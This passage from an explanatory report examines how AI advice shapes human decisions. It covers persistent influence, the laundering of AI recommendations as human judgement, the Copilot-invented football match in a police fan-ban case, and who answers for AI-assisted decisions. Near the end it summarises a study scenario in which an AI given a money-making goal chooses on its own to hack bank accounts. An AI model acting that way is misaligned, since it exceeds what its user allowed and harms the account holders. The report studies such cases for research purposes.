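Noticing the AI's mistakes was not enough to prevent the habit. In the third 2023 experiment, about 81% of participants said they had detected errors. Practising without the AI first didn't help either, since the error rate in the group that did so rose from 7% to 37% when the AI was introduced. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on judging a case before seeing the AI's answer, although these participants had practised on other samples and had not recorded a judgement on the same one.

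The evidence on warnings is mixed. In the second experiment of 2026, warned participants made about half as many errors as unwarned ones, both with and without the AI. In the third, the warning hardly changed how often people followed the AI. Vicente and Matute conclude that it still reduced the carry-over, because only unwarned participants did significantly worse than the never-assisted group after the AI was gone. But warned and unwarned participants did not differ significantly from each other, so the drop from 24% to 15% could be due to chance. The warning also did not stop people from sorting the ambiguous samples the AI's way.

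*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* gives a stronger hint that advice can influence people who mostly reject it. Its participants became more biased after working repeatedly with a biased AI system, even though they changed their answer in only about a third of the cases where the system disagreed with them. Their increased bias could still have come from the cases in which they did change their answer.

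The later decisions in the tissue experiments also came after very little time. The online versions from 2026 took about 14 minutes in total, so the habit had to last only a few minutes.

### Confidence borrowed from an AI

An AI system can also leave people feeling certain after they stop using it. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to predict from a short profile whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered 40 questions alone, then 40 with an AI system that displayed its confidence, then another 40 alone. The AI was right 80% of the time and about 80% confident on average. Participants were right about 64% of the time without its help.

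The gap between participants' average confidence and the AI's narrowed by 0.42 standard deviations while the AI was present, and was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start after the AI was removed. Someone who is right 64% of the time and moves towards 80% confidence may become surer of answers that are no better. When participants learned after each question whether they had been right, the narrowing that remained after the AI was removed was no longer significant.

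Li and colleagues varied how much say participants had. Some made the final decision, some were overruled if the AI was more confident, and some watched the AI decide everything. The effect did not differ significantly between these groups, so people may not need to adopt an AI's advice to absorb its confidence. However, the study did not separate people who accepted the AI's predictions from people who rejected them. It also had no group that answered all 120 questions without AI, so it is unclear how much of the lasting change came from practice.

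### Writing suggestions that people refuse

Studies of writing assistants come closest to testing rejected advice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. An assistant that favoured one side changed both what they wrote and their answers to a survey afterwards.

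*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues with 2,582 participants. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in schools, either alone or with AI suggestions in favour of testing that they could insert by pressing a key. Those who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions.

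The second experiment covered four topics, including the death penalty and fracking, and recorded attitudes weeks before the writing task. Participants who wrote with the AI again shifted towards its position, while those who wrote alone did not. Some participants learned before writing that the AI was biased and others learned afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift. "Nothing helped", the senior author, Mor Naaman, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

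But people can refuse to insert a sentence without rejecting its argument. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports interviews in which people turned down suggestions because they disagreed, but also because they wanted to keep their own voice, be original or avoid an interruption. A writer who agrees with a suggestion and puts it in their own words has accepted the advice. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those who received AI suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, so most of them probably didn't distrust the system.

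The 30% also chose to refuse. People who already supported testing might have refused because they had plenty to say and needed no help, which would make it look as if the AI had persuaded them. The second experiment makes it possible to address this problem by comparing refusers' attitudes with their own earlier ones. That comparison would not show whether the change lasts, because the researchers measured only short-term effects, according to Dolan.

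The tissue experiments therefore observed people after the AI was gone but didn't isolate those who had rejected its advice. The writing experiments identified people who had refused the advice but tested them almost immediately. No study of AI advice described here identified people who had rejected it and then tested them later.

### From one person's memory to an institution

Nearly all of this research concerns individuals. Vicente and Matute cite one exception, a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions, apparently because they had worked out what those predictions were based on. The case suggests that professionals can pick up a system's patterns of decision-making at work, but it doesn't show that they pick them up from advice they reject.

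Staff turnover should weaken any effect that exists only in the minds of officials who saw the proposal. If a rejected proposal makes officials order closures 5 days longer and a fifth of the staff leave each year, about half of the original staff remain after three years, and the average effect falls to about 2.6 days even if nobody forgets anything. But newcomers learn from colleagues. Jacobs and Campbell (1961) tested this in *The Perpetuation of an Arbitrary Tradition through Several Generations of a Laboratory Microculture*. They planted confederates who exaggerated how far a point of light had moved, then replaced the group's members one at a time. Traces of the exaggeration faded steadily but lasted for four or five generations after the last confederate had left. Newcomers in that experiment heard the exaggerated estimates stated seriously, which would not happen with a proposal that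 everybody had openly dismissed.

The effect of a rejected AI proposal on later decisions can depend on whether the written record includes the reason for rejecting it. If a file reads "The AI system proposed revocation, and we rejected it because the violations were minor", later officials can see why the option was dismissed. If the file lists only "options considered: fine, closure, revocation", a new official could assume that experienced colleagues had seriously weighed revocation, without knowing that it came from an AI. A crisis team could make the same mistake if it finds the missile strike proposed last year in a list of prepared options.

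Group debate lets people remind each other why they rejected something. London and Nunez (2000), in *The Effect of Jury Deliberations on Jurors' Propensity to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, found that deliberation reduced the influence of evidence jurors were supposed to ignore. But a committee that argues about revocation at five meetings also repeats the idea each time, and Walter and Tukachinsky found that repetition made corrections less effective.

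Dismissed advice may have its most lasting effect through the decision itself. Other officials may now treat the 40-day closure that followed the rejected 180-day proposal as a precedent. They never saw the AI's proposal, so its influence doesn't depend on their remembering it, and no warning about the system would make them doubt the 40-day figure.

### An experiment that would settle it

To test whether rejected AI advice persists, researchers could ask officials to judge two restaurants, one now and one later. For the first, they would randomly assign the officials to the same three groups as in the missile-strike example: no AI list, a list of a fine and a short closure, or that list with revocation added. They would choose a case so minor that almost everybody would find revocation absurd. Each official would mark every option as acceptable or unacceptable and write down why, to record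 any rejection.

Everyone would then learn that a superior had settled the case with a 20-day closure. This would give all groups the same precedent, so any later difference between them would have to come from the list.

Officials would judge the second restaurant without any AI, either the same day or six weeks later, again assigned at random. They would list every penalty they might consider, choose one, and rate how dangerous the restaurant was. If those who had seen the revocation proposal gave higher danger ratings, their beliefs would have changed. If they only listed revocation more often, they would have remembered an option. The differences should be smaller after six weeks if officials simply forget, but larger if there is a sleeper effect. Half of the officials in the delayed groups could first get a note of what they had rejected and why. If the proposal had regained influence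 because they had forgotten its source, the note should reduce that influence.

Testing for habits would require a separate experiment with many cases, such as the tissue task with participants told clearly that the AI gets one kind of sample wrong.

The analysis should include the few officials who accept revocation. Removing them would take the harshest members out of the exposed group but leave similar people in the other groups. If only 3% accept it, they can account for at most 3 percentage points of any difference in choices.

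To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share choosing closure, a study like this would need about 385 people per group. To detect a 10-point increase in the proposal's effect over six weeks, it would need about 770 people in each of the four groups being compared. If a quarter of the participants failed to return, researchers would have to recruit more than 1,000 for each delayed group. A version that studied institutions could replace half of each team between the two decisions and vary whether the file gives the reason for the rejection, but it would need hundreds of teams.

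## Laundering: presenting AI recommendations as human judgement

Laundering means presenting an AI system's recommendation as human judgement, knowingly or not. It changes the attributed source of a decision but may not change the decision itself. Suppose an AI system proposes closing a restaurant for 40 days, and the official copies the number and the reasons into the file as "officer's assessment". The restaurant still closes for 40 days, but the owner's lawyer will ask what the official saw in the kitchen instead of what data the system used. A supervisor who would have checked the system's figures may also trust them because they appear to come from a colleague.

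The source can get lost in several ways, which differ mainly in what people know about it:

| Form | In the licensing office | What the person knows |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate concealment | The official deletes the system's name from the draft before filing it | Knows the source and hides it |
| Signature with little review | The official signs 60 of the system's proposals in half an hour | Knows the source, and implies a review that hardly took place |
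| Honest misremembering | A month later, the official recalls the 40 days as their own idea | Sincerely gets the source wrong |
| Institutional laundering | The director sets the system to close more restaurants, then says the system decided | Knows that the choice was the director's own |

An institution can do the reverse and falsely attribute a person's decision to its AI system to avoid responsibility. This belongs with the other cases because it also misleads outsiders about who made the decision.

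It can be hard to prove that an official signed with little review, since one who signs quickly may simply have easy cases, but sometimes the speed leaves little doubt. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 claims they rejected over two months, using a system that flagged the claims for them. Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. The system was a simple matching algorithm, but the same thing could happen with any software that fills in an answer for a person to sign.

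### Agency laundering

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2019), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, analyse how people and institutions use systems to obscure their own choices. Their first example, which involves no computers, is a university department chair who wants to abolish a subject. She has the power to do so but doesn't want to face its supporters, so she appoints a committee of people she knows oppose the subject. When the supporters complain, she replies that the committee decided.

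The definition requires five conditions to hold. Suppose the director of the licensing office wants more closures, lowers the risk score at which the AI system recommends closure, and tells angry owners that an objective system assessed them.

1. The director is morally responsible for closures. This requires a role with duties attached, actions that help explain the result, and the capacity to act deliberately with access to the relevant facts.
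2. The director ensures that something else, here the AI system, also helps to cause the closures.
3. The director credits the system, openly or by implication, with morally relevant qualities such as neutrality or reliability.
4. The system's involvement and its supposed neutrality hide how far the director caused the closures.
5. As a result, the director fails to give an adequate account of something for which they are responsible.

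The fifth condition separates laundering from ordinary delegation. Rubel and colleagues imagine another chair who also wants to abolish the subject. She knows that any committee would vote to keep it, but appoints one because she believes in running the department democratically. The first four conditions plausibly hold for her too, but she owes her colleagues only an explanation of why she set up the committee, and she can give a true one. Likewise, a director who lowered the threshold after a public vote, and told the owners so, would not be laundering.

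On this view, laundering can be wrong even when the decision itself is good, because it prevents people with a legitimate interest from asking for the real reasons. Rubel and colleagues therefore distinguish laundering from manipulation. The ride-hailing company Uber reminds drivers when they are close to an earnings goal, which may be manipulative, but it is open about using these reminders to keep them working. It was less open about its predictions of surge pricing (higher fares when demand is high). Uber defined the surge periods and used them to get drivers on the road, yet its co-founder Travis Kalanick said, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price."

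It is unclear how much intention laundering requires. Rubel and colleagues say that Facebook laundered its agency, even if it was merely negligent, when it explained that algorithms had created the anti-Semitic advertising categories that reporters found in 2017. That is hard to reconcile with the example of the two department chairs, who differ in little except their motives. One answer is that Facebook had chosen to sell targeted advertising with minimal supervision, and should have explained that choice instead of pointing to the algorithm. But by that standard, almost any company that responds to a complaint with an incomplete explanation would be laundering its agency. The definition is most useful when critics can name the particular choice that the explanation leaves out, as they can with the lowered threshold.

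### What a banker's involvement adds

People have a reason to attribute AI advice to a human if others then follow it more readily. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested whether attributing advice to a human has this effect at one of Germany's largest savings banks.

The researchers trained a model on about a million past loans to predict which borrowers would default, and it was right 73% of the time. Each of 27 bankers then assessed ten loans, once alone and once after seeing the model's risk ratings. The bankers' final recommendations matched the model's in 70% of cases and were 3 percentage points less accurate, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

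In autumn 2021, 137 customers at two branches decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten loans, received advice, and decided again. A lottery turned one decision into real money for at least a tenth of them. The researchers randomly assigned each customer one of three descriptions of the advisor:

| Described as | Advice given | Customers analysed |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system | The model's own | 45 |
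| A banker who had worked with AI | The bankers' most common final advice on each loan | 42 |
| A banker | The same bankers' advice, with no mention of AI | 43 |

After adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers, Yang and colleagues found that people followed the banker working with AI 15.5 percentage points more often than the AI alone (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 24.5). On the four loans where the two sources gave identical advice, 79% of final decisions matched the advice when it came from the banker working with AI, compared with 68% when it came from the AI alone.

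Customers followed advice from a banker and an AI together about 5 points less than advice from a banker alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If they had thought the two made a better team, they should have followed the joint advice more. Yang and colleagues conclude that the banker's involvement was a cue that made the advice feel more reassuring without making it seem more accurate.

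However, the bank's customers may have thought bankers were better than AI, which would also explain why adding an AI to the banker made no difference. They were also told how accurate the AI was but not how accurate the banker was. A follow-up with 100 people online is better evidence on this point because all of them received the same advice and learned that it was right about 70% of the time. The researchers again attributed the effect mainly to emotional trust, but they measured that trust with a questionnaire and didn't vary it at random.

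The 15.5-point gain from involving a banker didn't come from deceit, because bankers had the final say and customers knew about both the banker and the AI. Customers who heard only about a banker got a misleading account, but hiding the AI produced no clear gain. Its effect on compliance could be anything from a drop of about 2 points to a rise of 13, given the data.

To measure the effect of laundering, researchers would have to present the model's unaltered advice under a banker's name, which a bank could hardly allow. Laundering would probably make customers more likely to follow the advice if they respond to a banker's presence rather than to what the banker contributes. In this experiment, following the advice more closely helped customers, whose estimated payoffs were 45% higher when a banker worked with the AI than when the AI advised them alone, but they would presumably follow bad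 advice just as readily if it carried a banker's name.

### Why people hide their use of AI

Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found that people who disclose using AI are trusted less, apparently because others see the use of AI as less legitimate. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that the research included 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Wording the disclosure differently didn't prevent the loss of trust, and neither did making it compulsory. The loss was smaller among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, but Schilke and Reimann found that it didn't disappear.

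*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants. People expected others to think them less competent and less motivated if they used AI at work, and others did think so. These judgements also affected how participants assessed job candidates. An official who fears looking lazy for using AI may therefore be right.

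*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared disclosures that gave different levels of detail about AI use in news writing, and found that only some of them reduced readers' trust. Readers also wanted more transparency, even though it could make them trust the article less. The loss of trust may fade as people come to assume that everyone uses AI, because they would then learn little from a disclosure.

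Hiding the AI's role is risky, since Schilke and Reimann's findings suggest that exposure damages trust more than disclosure does, as the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* explains. Somebody who cares only about their own reputation might compare the two costs. Let *d* be the trust lost by disclosing, *e* the trust lost on exposure, and *q* the chance of exposure. Concealment costs less on average if

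*q* × *e* < *d*, or *q* < *d*/*e*

If disclosing AI use lowers trust by 10 points and being exposed lowers it by 25, concealment loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 40%. An official who thinks one in ten such cases comes to light will keep quiet, although exposure would lower trust by more than twice as much as disclosure.

These experiments establish a motive, and surveys suggest that many people act on it. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, more than half of the employees who used AI at work said they had presented AI-generated content as their own. That content could be anything from a tidied-up email to a decision about someone's livelihood, so the survey doesn't show how often people launder recommendations.

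In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler and colleagues found that participants did not consider themselves the owners of text an AI had written for them, but still tended not to name the AI as an author. Participants treated human ghostwriters in much the same way, which suggests that people leave AI uncredited partly because of an old habit of not crediting helpers.

### Forgetting whose idea it was

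Even honest people can't disclose AI help they don't remember. Zindulka and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, had 184 people come up with ideas and develop them in writing, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, the participants tried to identify which ideas and texts they had produced with AI. They were less accurate about work that had involved AI, and accuracy dropped most when they had combined their own work with the AI's, for example by developing its idea themselves.

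Older research on human groups found a similar problem. Stark, Perfect and Newstead (2005), in *When elaboration leads to appropriation*, asked people to think of new uses for everyday objects and then to improve on some of each other's ideas. A week later, participants were more likely to claim another person's idea as their own if they had tried to improve it. Merely imagining the idea did not have as strong an effect.

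Reshaping a recommendation is this kind of work. An official who cuts the AI's proposed closure from 60 days to 40, drops the second inspection and writes new reasons has improved an idea that was not their own, and a month later may sincerely remember it as theirs. Officials who copy the proposal unchanged may remember its source better. If so, an office that asks its staff at the end of the year which decisions involved AI will tend to miss the cases where they put the most thought into the advice. People can also make the opposite error and credit the AI for ideas they had themselves.

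### A football match that never took place

In November 2025, the English football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham with no Maccabi fans in the ground. Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which advises on the safety of sports events, had recommended giving them no tickets, mainly because of advice from West Midlands Police. The police had emphasised disorder at Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier. According to *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by parliament's Home Affairs Committee, some of the key claims about Amsterdam came from a query to Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

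The dates below come from the committee, a letter by the force's chief constable, Craig Guildford (2026), and *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* by the chief inspector of constabulary, Andy Cooke (2026). The silver commander draws up the plan for policing an event, and the gold commander sets the strategy.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 September 2025 | The force's intelligence manager uses Copilot to find Maccabi's last match in Britain, and emails the result to the silver commander, who notes it in the plan |
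| 17 September | The intelligence manager presents it at the first strategy meeting |
| 10 October | The gold commander sends the safety group's chair a letter with inaccurate claims about Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search |
| 16 October | The safety group advises the ban |
| 24 October | The group reconsiders, using a police report that describes a 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham United |
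| 1 December | Guildford tells the committee that the West Ham reference came from "social media scraping", and denies that it came from an AI search |
| 6 January 2026 | Guildford tells the committee that the force does not use AI and that the reference came from a Google search |
| 9 January | Guildford learns about the Copilot search, and corrects the record three days later |

The match between Maccabi and West Ham never took place. While Guildford was denying any use of AI, another interviewee told Cooke's inspectors that the match was "an AI hallucination" from Copilot. A football officer had also run a Google search, so the search in Guildford's account was real, but he left out the AI.

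The imaginary match did not cause the original ban, because the safety group saw the claim about it only when reconsidering the decision. Other claims from an AI search reached the group's chair six days before the ban, but nobody can say whether they were decisive. Cooke found that the police's spoken briefings before the decision were largely accurate, though he noted that the commanders would have had the false claims in mind when they made their recommendation. The commanders also had real reasons to consider the actual match high-risk, including intelligence that some local people planned to arm themselves.

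Copilot wasn't responsible for every error. The police report claimed that 5,000 Dutch officers were deployed in Amsterdam, a figure Guildford later called a "professional assumption". It also claimed that Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river, but Dutch police told the inspectors that someone, apparently a member of a pro-Palestinian group, had thrown a Maccabi supporter into a canal. The committee did not publish a list of the claims that came from Copilot, so the river claim may have been a human mistake.

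Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had affected how the police assessed the Maccabi fans. The false claims fitted what the commanders already believed, and the intelligence staff who should have validated the report didn't see all of it. This resembles selective adoption, except that the commanders may not have known some of the claims they accepted came from an AI.

The record does not establish deliberate concealment. The Home Affairs Committee concluded that Guildford had not intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence. It criticised him for failing to find out. The committee also saw evidence that the Copilot search was unauthorised. In August 2026, the police watchdog, the IOPC, announced that it was investigating Guildford and four others, including a staff member who allegedly used inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing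 to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC had not decided whether anyone had a case to answer.

The case therefore looks most like a signature with little review. An unchecked search result became an entry in a commander's plan and then a statement by a police force, gaining authority at each step. Copilot supplied factual claims and did not, as far as the public record shows, recommend a ban, so the case is evidence that AI-generated claims can pass as police intelligence, not that an AI made the decision. It also shows that an official position against AI may achieve little. The chief constable believed his force didn't use AI, which made it harder for him to recognise an AI's mistake.

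### When an idea from an AI needs no label

Suppose an AI system suggests that a restaurant's cold store may be faulty. An official visits, measures the temperature, finds it too high and orders a repair. It would be odd to call this laundering, even though the official doesn't mention AI in the order.

The argument for not disclosing the AI's role is that an idea's source is separate from its justification. Officials don't report that an idea came from a colleague at lunch. The thermometer reading justifies the repair, and anyone can check it, so the official can fully account for the decision by Rubel and colleagues' standard. Disclosure might even mislead the owner, because the trust penalty could make them doubt a sound finding over a suggestion that no longer matters.

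The argument for disclosure is that people can't easily tell whether their justification is independent of the AI's recommendation. If anchoring works through selective recall, an official who sees a proposal for a 40-day closure and then thinks of four good reasons for 40 days might have found four equally good reasons for 20 if the proposal had been 20. A temperature reading would be the same whoever suggested taking it, but the length of a closure is a matter of judgement that no measurement can settle.

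Others may also need to know the source of a recommendation to count opinions correctly. Suppose a closure is as likely to be justified as not, and two inspectors, each right 80% of the time, independently recommend it. Each recommendation multiplies the odds by 4, so the odds become 16 to 1 and the chance that the closure is justified is 94%. If both inspectors copied the same AI system, which is also right 80% of the time, there is only one opinion and the chance is 80%. A supervisor who doesn't know about the AI will be too confident, even if both inspectors can defend their recommendations.

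A reasonable rule is that people should disclose the AI's role unless their decision rests entirely on things they have checked without it. The repair order needs no disclosure under this rule. The West Ham match does, because no officer looked up the fixture in the competition's records, which would have shown that it didn't exist. A closure length chosen after seeing the AI's number usually needs disclosure too, unless a published scale of penalties dictates it or the official wrote down the same number beforehand. Opinions presented as independent need a label whenever their authors consulted the same system, even if the authors can defend them well.

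### What records of origin can establish

A record of origin shows where each part of a decision came from. It can be a log of what a system displayed and when, a document's version history, or a label that an official adds to a claim, such as "Copilot, not checked". These records can show that a proposal was on screen before the official decided, that the final text repeats the proposal's wording, and that the official had the file open for only 30 seconds.

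Shared mistakes are especially good evidence of copying. Two documents that describe the same nonexistent football match almost certainly have a common source. A shared fact is weaker evidence, because two people who both write that a restaurant failed its inspection may have read the same public report.

But a log can't show that the AI changed the decision. The official may already have had 40 days in mind, and a first estimate recorded before the proposal appeared would help to settle that. Matching wording doesn't show that the official failed to think either, since a careful person may copy a sentence because it is right. An empty log doesn't show that nobody used AI, because someone can ask a chatbot on a private phone, and unauthorised use is the most likely to go unrecorded.

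Logging makes it riskier to conceal AI use on the office's own system. But if disclosure still carries a penalty, some staff will move to private tools, where they are less likely to be exposed and the office has no record. Labels work better if supervisors treat "AI, checked against the inspection report" as a sign of careful work, and if staff add them as they write, because after a week they may not clearly remember what came from the AI.

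Records matter for human sources too. On 1 October 2025, a West Midlands officer spoke by video to the Dutch commanders who had policed the Ajax match. Nobody recorded the call. The officer took notes by hand, turned them into an email eight days later and threw the notes away. Cooke's inspectors interviewed people on both sides of the call but could not establish exactly what the Dutch police had said. By contrast, Guildford could date the Copilot search to the day and trace its result from an email to a plan, a meeting and a report.

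## Accountability diffusion: who answers for a decision after AI advice

When people and AI systems both contribute to a decision, the duty to answer for it can become unclear or disappear, a problem called accountability diffusion. Even a complete record of where the decision came from doesn't settle who has to answer for it. Some of the confusion comes from the word "responsible", which can mean that somebody caused an outcome, deserves blame for it, is legally liable for it, or owes an explanation to the people it affected.

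Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, imagine a bank where a loan officer and an AI model have been rejecting qualified applicants from a legally protected group. The loan officer says she followed the workflow, the vendor says the model only made recommendations, and the compliance unit can't find a single action that caused the harm. Suppose also that the vendor trained the model on decades of biased loan decisions, and that the head of lending told staff to follow it unless they could justify an exception in writing. The four kinds of responsibility could then fall on four different parties:

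| Kind of responsibility | Question | Party |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Whose actions produced the rejections? | Mainly the vendor, whose training data taught the model to reject these applicants |
| Blame | Whom do the applicants condemn? | The loan officer, who signed the letters |
| Legal liability | Who has to pay compensation? | The bank, as the lender |
| Duty to explain | Who owes the applicants the real reasons? | The head of lending, who chose the system and the rule about exceptions |

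The bank could pay compensation without anybody explaining what happened, and the loan officer could apologise but not change the model. If the head of lending told applicants that an objective system had assessed them, that would be agency laundering. In a real bank, several of these people would share causal responsibility, making it even easier for each to blame somebody else.

### Three views of who is responsible

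Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that sometimes no person has enough control over a machine to be responsible for what it does. He calls this the responsibility gap. In his view, people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. The manual of an ordinary machine tells its operator what the machine will do, so control and responsibility pass from the manufacturer to the operator. But a machine that learns can change its own rules while in use. In one of his examples, an adaptive lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, which makes the executive miss an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, and nobody in the building chose it.

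Matthias was mostly concerned with machines that act without human intervention. He also discusses a system that diagnoses lung cancer, and considers having an expert verify every diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He rejects this because the system was meant for places that have no expert. With an AI advisor, a person always makes the final choice, but this closes the gap only if that person has the knowledge Matthias requires. An official who has three minutes for each file and can't see why the system proposes a 180-day closure can refuse it, but has little basis for deciding whether to.

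*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the opposite danger, that one person gets too much of the blame. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open and cooling water was draining away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the tank they used to estimate it stayed full throughout the accident. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks even though a pipe kept clogging. The *Los Angeles Times* reported on its front page that the accident was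 "Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but argues that the focus on them hid the decisions of designers, managers and regulators.

Both ideas can apply to the same accident. Perhaps nobody had enough control to deserve all the blame, but the person nearest the controls received it anyway.

The simplest reply to Matthias is that whoever has the final say remains fully responsible, because the advisor only gives advice. The law often works this way in medicine. According to *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, traditional legal doctrines place liability on clinicians, although AI complicates this. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, which covers the UK and Ireland, reports that courts have seemed reluctant to hold developers liable and have looked to the final decision instead. Radiologists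 disagree about who should be legally responsible. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for an AI system's errors, and 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

When one person is responsible, everybody knows whom to ask, and that person has a reason to check the advice. An official who doesn't have time to check can tell a superior or refuse to sign. But the Cigna doctors who rejected claims almost instantly were following a process that somebody else had designed. The doctors are responsible for signing, and the people who designed the process are responsible for making such signatures normal. Holding the designers responsible doesn't reduce the doctors' responsibility. The final-say view is right that decision makers remain responsible when they take advice, but wrong if it implies that nobody else is.

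### How the rules of a decision create gaps and diffusion

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, give a precise version of the idea that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise. In their model, each participant acts once, in a fixed order, and knows what the earlier participants did. Participant *i* is responsible for a bad outcome if:

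the outcome occurred, and ∃ a choice for *i* such that, ∀ choices by later participants, it would not have occurred

In words, *i* could have prevented the outcome, whatever anyone did afterwards. When a bad outcome occurs, there is a responsibility gap if no participant meets this condition, and diffusion if two or more do.

Their example of a gap is a prisoner on death row who turns out to be innocent. In many American states, the prisoner escapes execution only if a clemency board and then the governor both support clemency. If the board refuses, the governor can't overrule it and so isn't responsible for the prisoner's death. But the board isn't responsible either, because it couldn't have guaranteed the prisoner's survival. The governor might have refused even if the board had agreed.

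Accountability diffuses, for example, when two factories pollute a river whose fish would have survived pollution from either one alone. Each factory could have saved the fish by not polluting, and each can blame the other.

The same thing can happen in the licensing office. Suppose the AI system first says "close" or "clear" about a restaurant that is in fact clean, and the official then does the same. Who is responsible for a wrongful closure depends on how the office combines the two answers:

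| Rule | What happens | Who could have guaranteed that the restaurant stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| The restaurant stays open only if both say "clear" | The system says "close" | Nobody: a gap |
| The restaurant closes only if both say "close" | Both say "close" | Both: diffusion |
| The system advises and the official decides | The official closes it | The official alone |

The "system" here must mean a person or company. Jiang and Naumov suggest that, for now, the owners and manufacturers of artificial agents should probably take on responsibility for what those agents do.

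The last row supports the final-say view. If the official is really free to ignore the advice, there is neither a gap nor diffusion. But an office can turn advice into a veto without announcing it, for example by installing software that won't issue a licence until the system has cleared the restaurant. The official may still be called the decision maker, but the rule in the first row now applies.

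A person can be responsible in this sense without deserving blame. Jiang and Naumov describe an uncle who braked at a yellow light, as a careful driver would, and was hit from behind by a lorry that couldn't stop in time. By their definition, the uncle alone was responsible, since driving on would have prevented the collision. The definition also ignores what people know. The official in the last row could have kept the restaurant open, but may have had no way of knowing that its kitchen was clean.

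Gaps and diffusion are easy to spot with two participants, but Jiang and Naumov prove that checking for them is computationally hard in general, even when everyone acts only once and in a known order. So a bank with a vendor, a compliance unit and several layers of approval may have a gap that nobody notices until something goes wrong.

### Whom people punish and blame

In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) used real money to test whom people hold responsible for decisions made after advice. Decision makers chose between keeping 100 points for themselves and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Some first read advice, written by GPT-4 or another person, recommending one of the options. A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged these choices and could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment.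 The decision maker lost 3 points for each point spent.

Participants spent an average of 5.41 points to punish a selfish choice made without advice, which resulted in an average fine of about 16 points. They spent 4.34 points (a fine of about 13) when the decision maker had followed selfish advice, and 6.12 points (a fine of about 18) when the decision maker had defied advice to be generous.

Whether the advice came from an AI or a person made no detectable difference. Participants punished decision makers who followed selfish advice by 4.33 points when the advisor was an AI and 4.35 when it was a person. When they divided responsibility between the decision maker and the advisor, they assigned about 36% to an AI whose selfish advice had been followed and about 38% to a human. An AI advisor thus gave decision makers a partial excuse, almost as good as the one a human advisor gave. Participants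 couldn't punish the advisors, which may have made them pay less attention to the source of the advice.

Nyilasy and colleagues tested whether people hold a person more responsible for a team's mistake when the other team member is an AI rather than a human. In four studies with 1,801 participants in total, people read about a two-member lending team that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and divided 100 points of responsibility between the members. The text didn't indicate which member was at fault. One member was always human, and that person got between 7 and roughly 14 points more when the other member was an AI.

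In the first study, participants imagined being on the team and took 48 points of responsibility when paired with an AI, compared with 41 when paired with a colleague. They still assigned slightly more than half of the responsibility to the AI. The increase seems to be partly because people see AI as less free to choose. In the second study, differences in perceived autonomy accounted for about 44% of the effect, although this is a statistical estimate and the researchers didn't vary perceived autonomy directly.

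The results seem to conflict with *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), where people often blamed the AI more than the human. Participants read about an AI system that stole money by hacking bank accounts, and rated the AI and the human on separate scales from 0 to 100.

| What the user did | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
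|---|---|---|
| Told the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| Told the AI to make money, and the AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| Didn't ask for money; the AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles so that the AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. Participants saw the human as the greater cause. This version most resembles advice because a person receives the AI's proposal and then acts on it.

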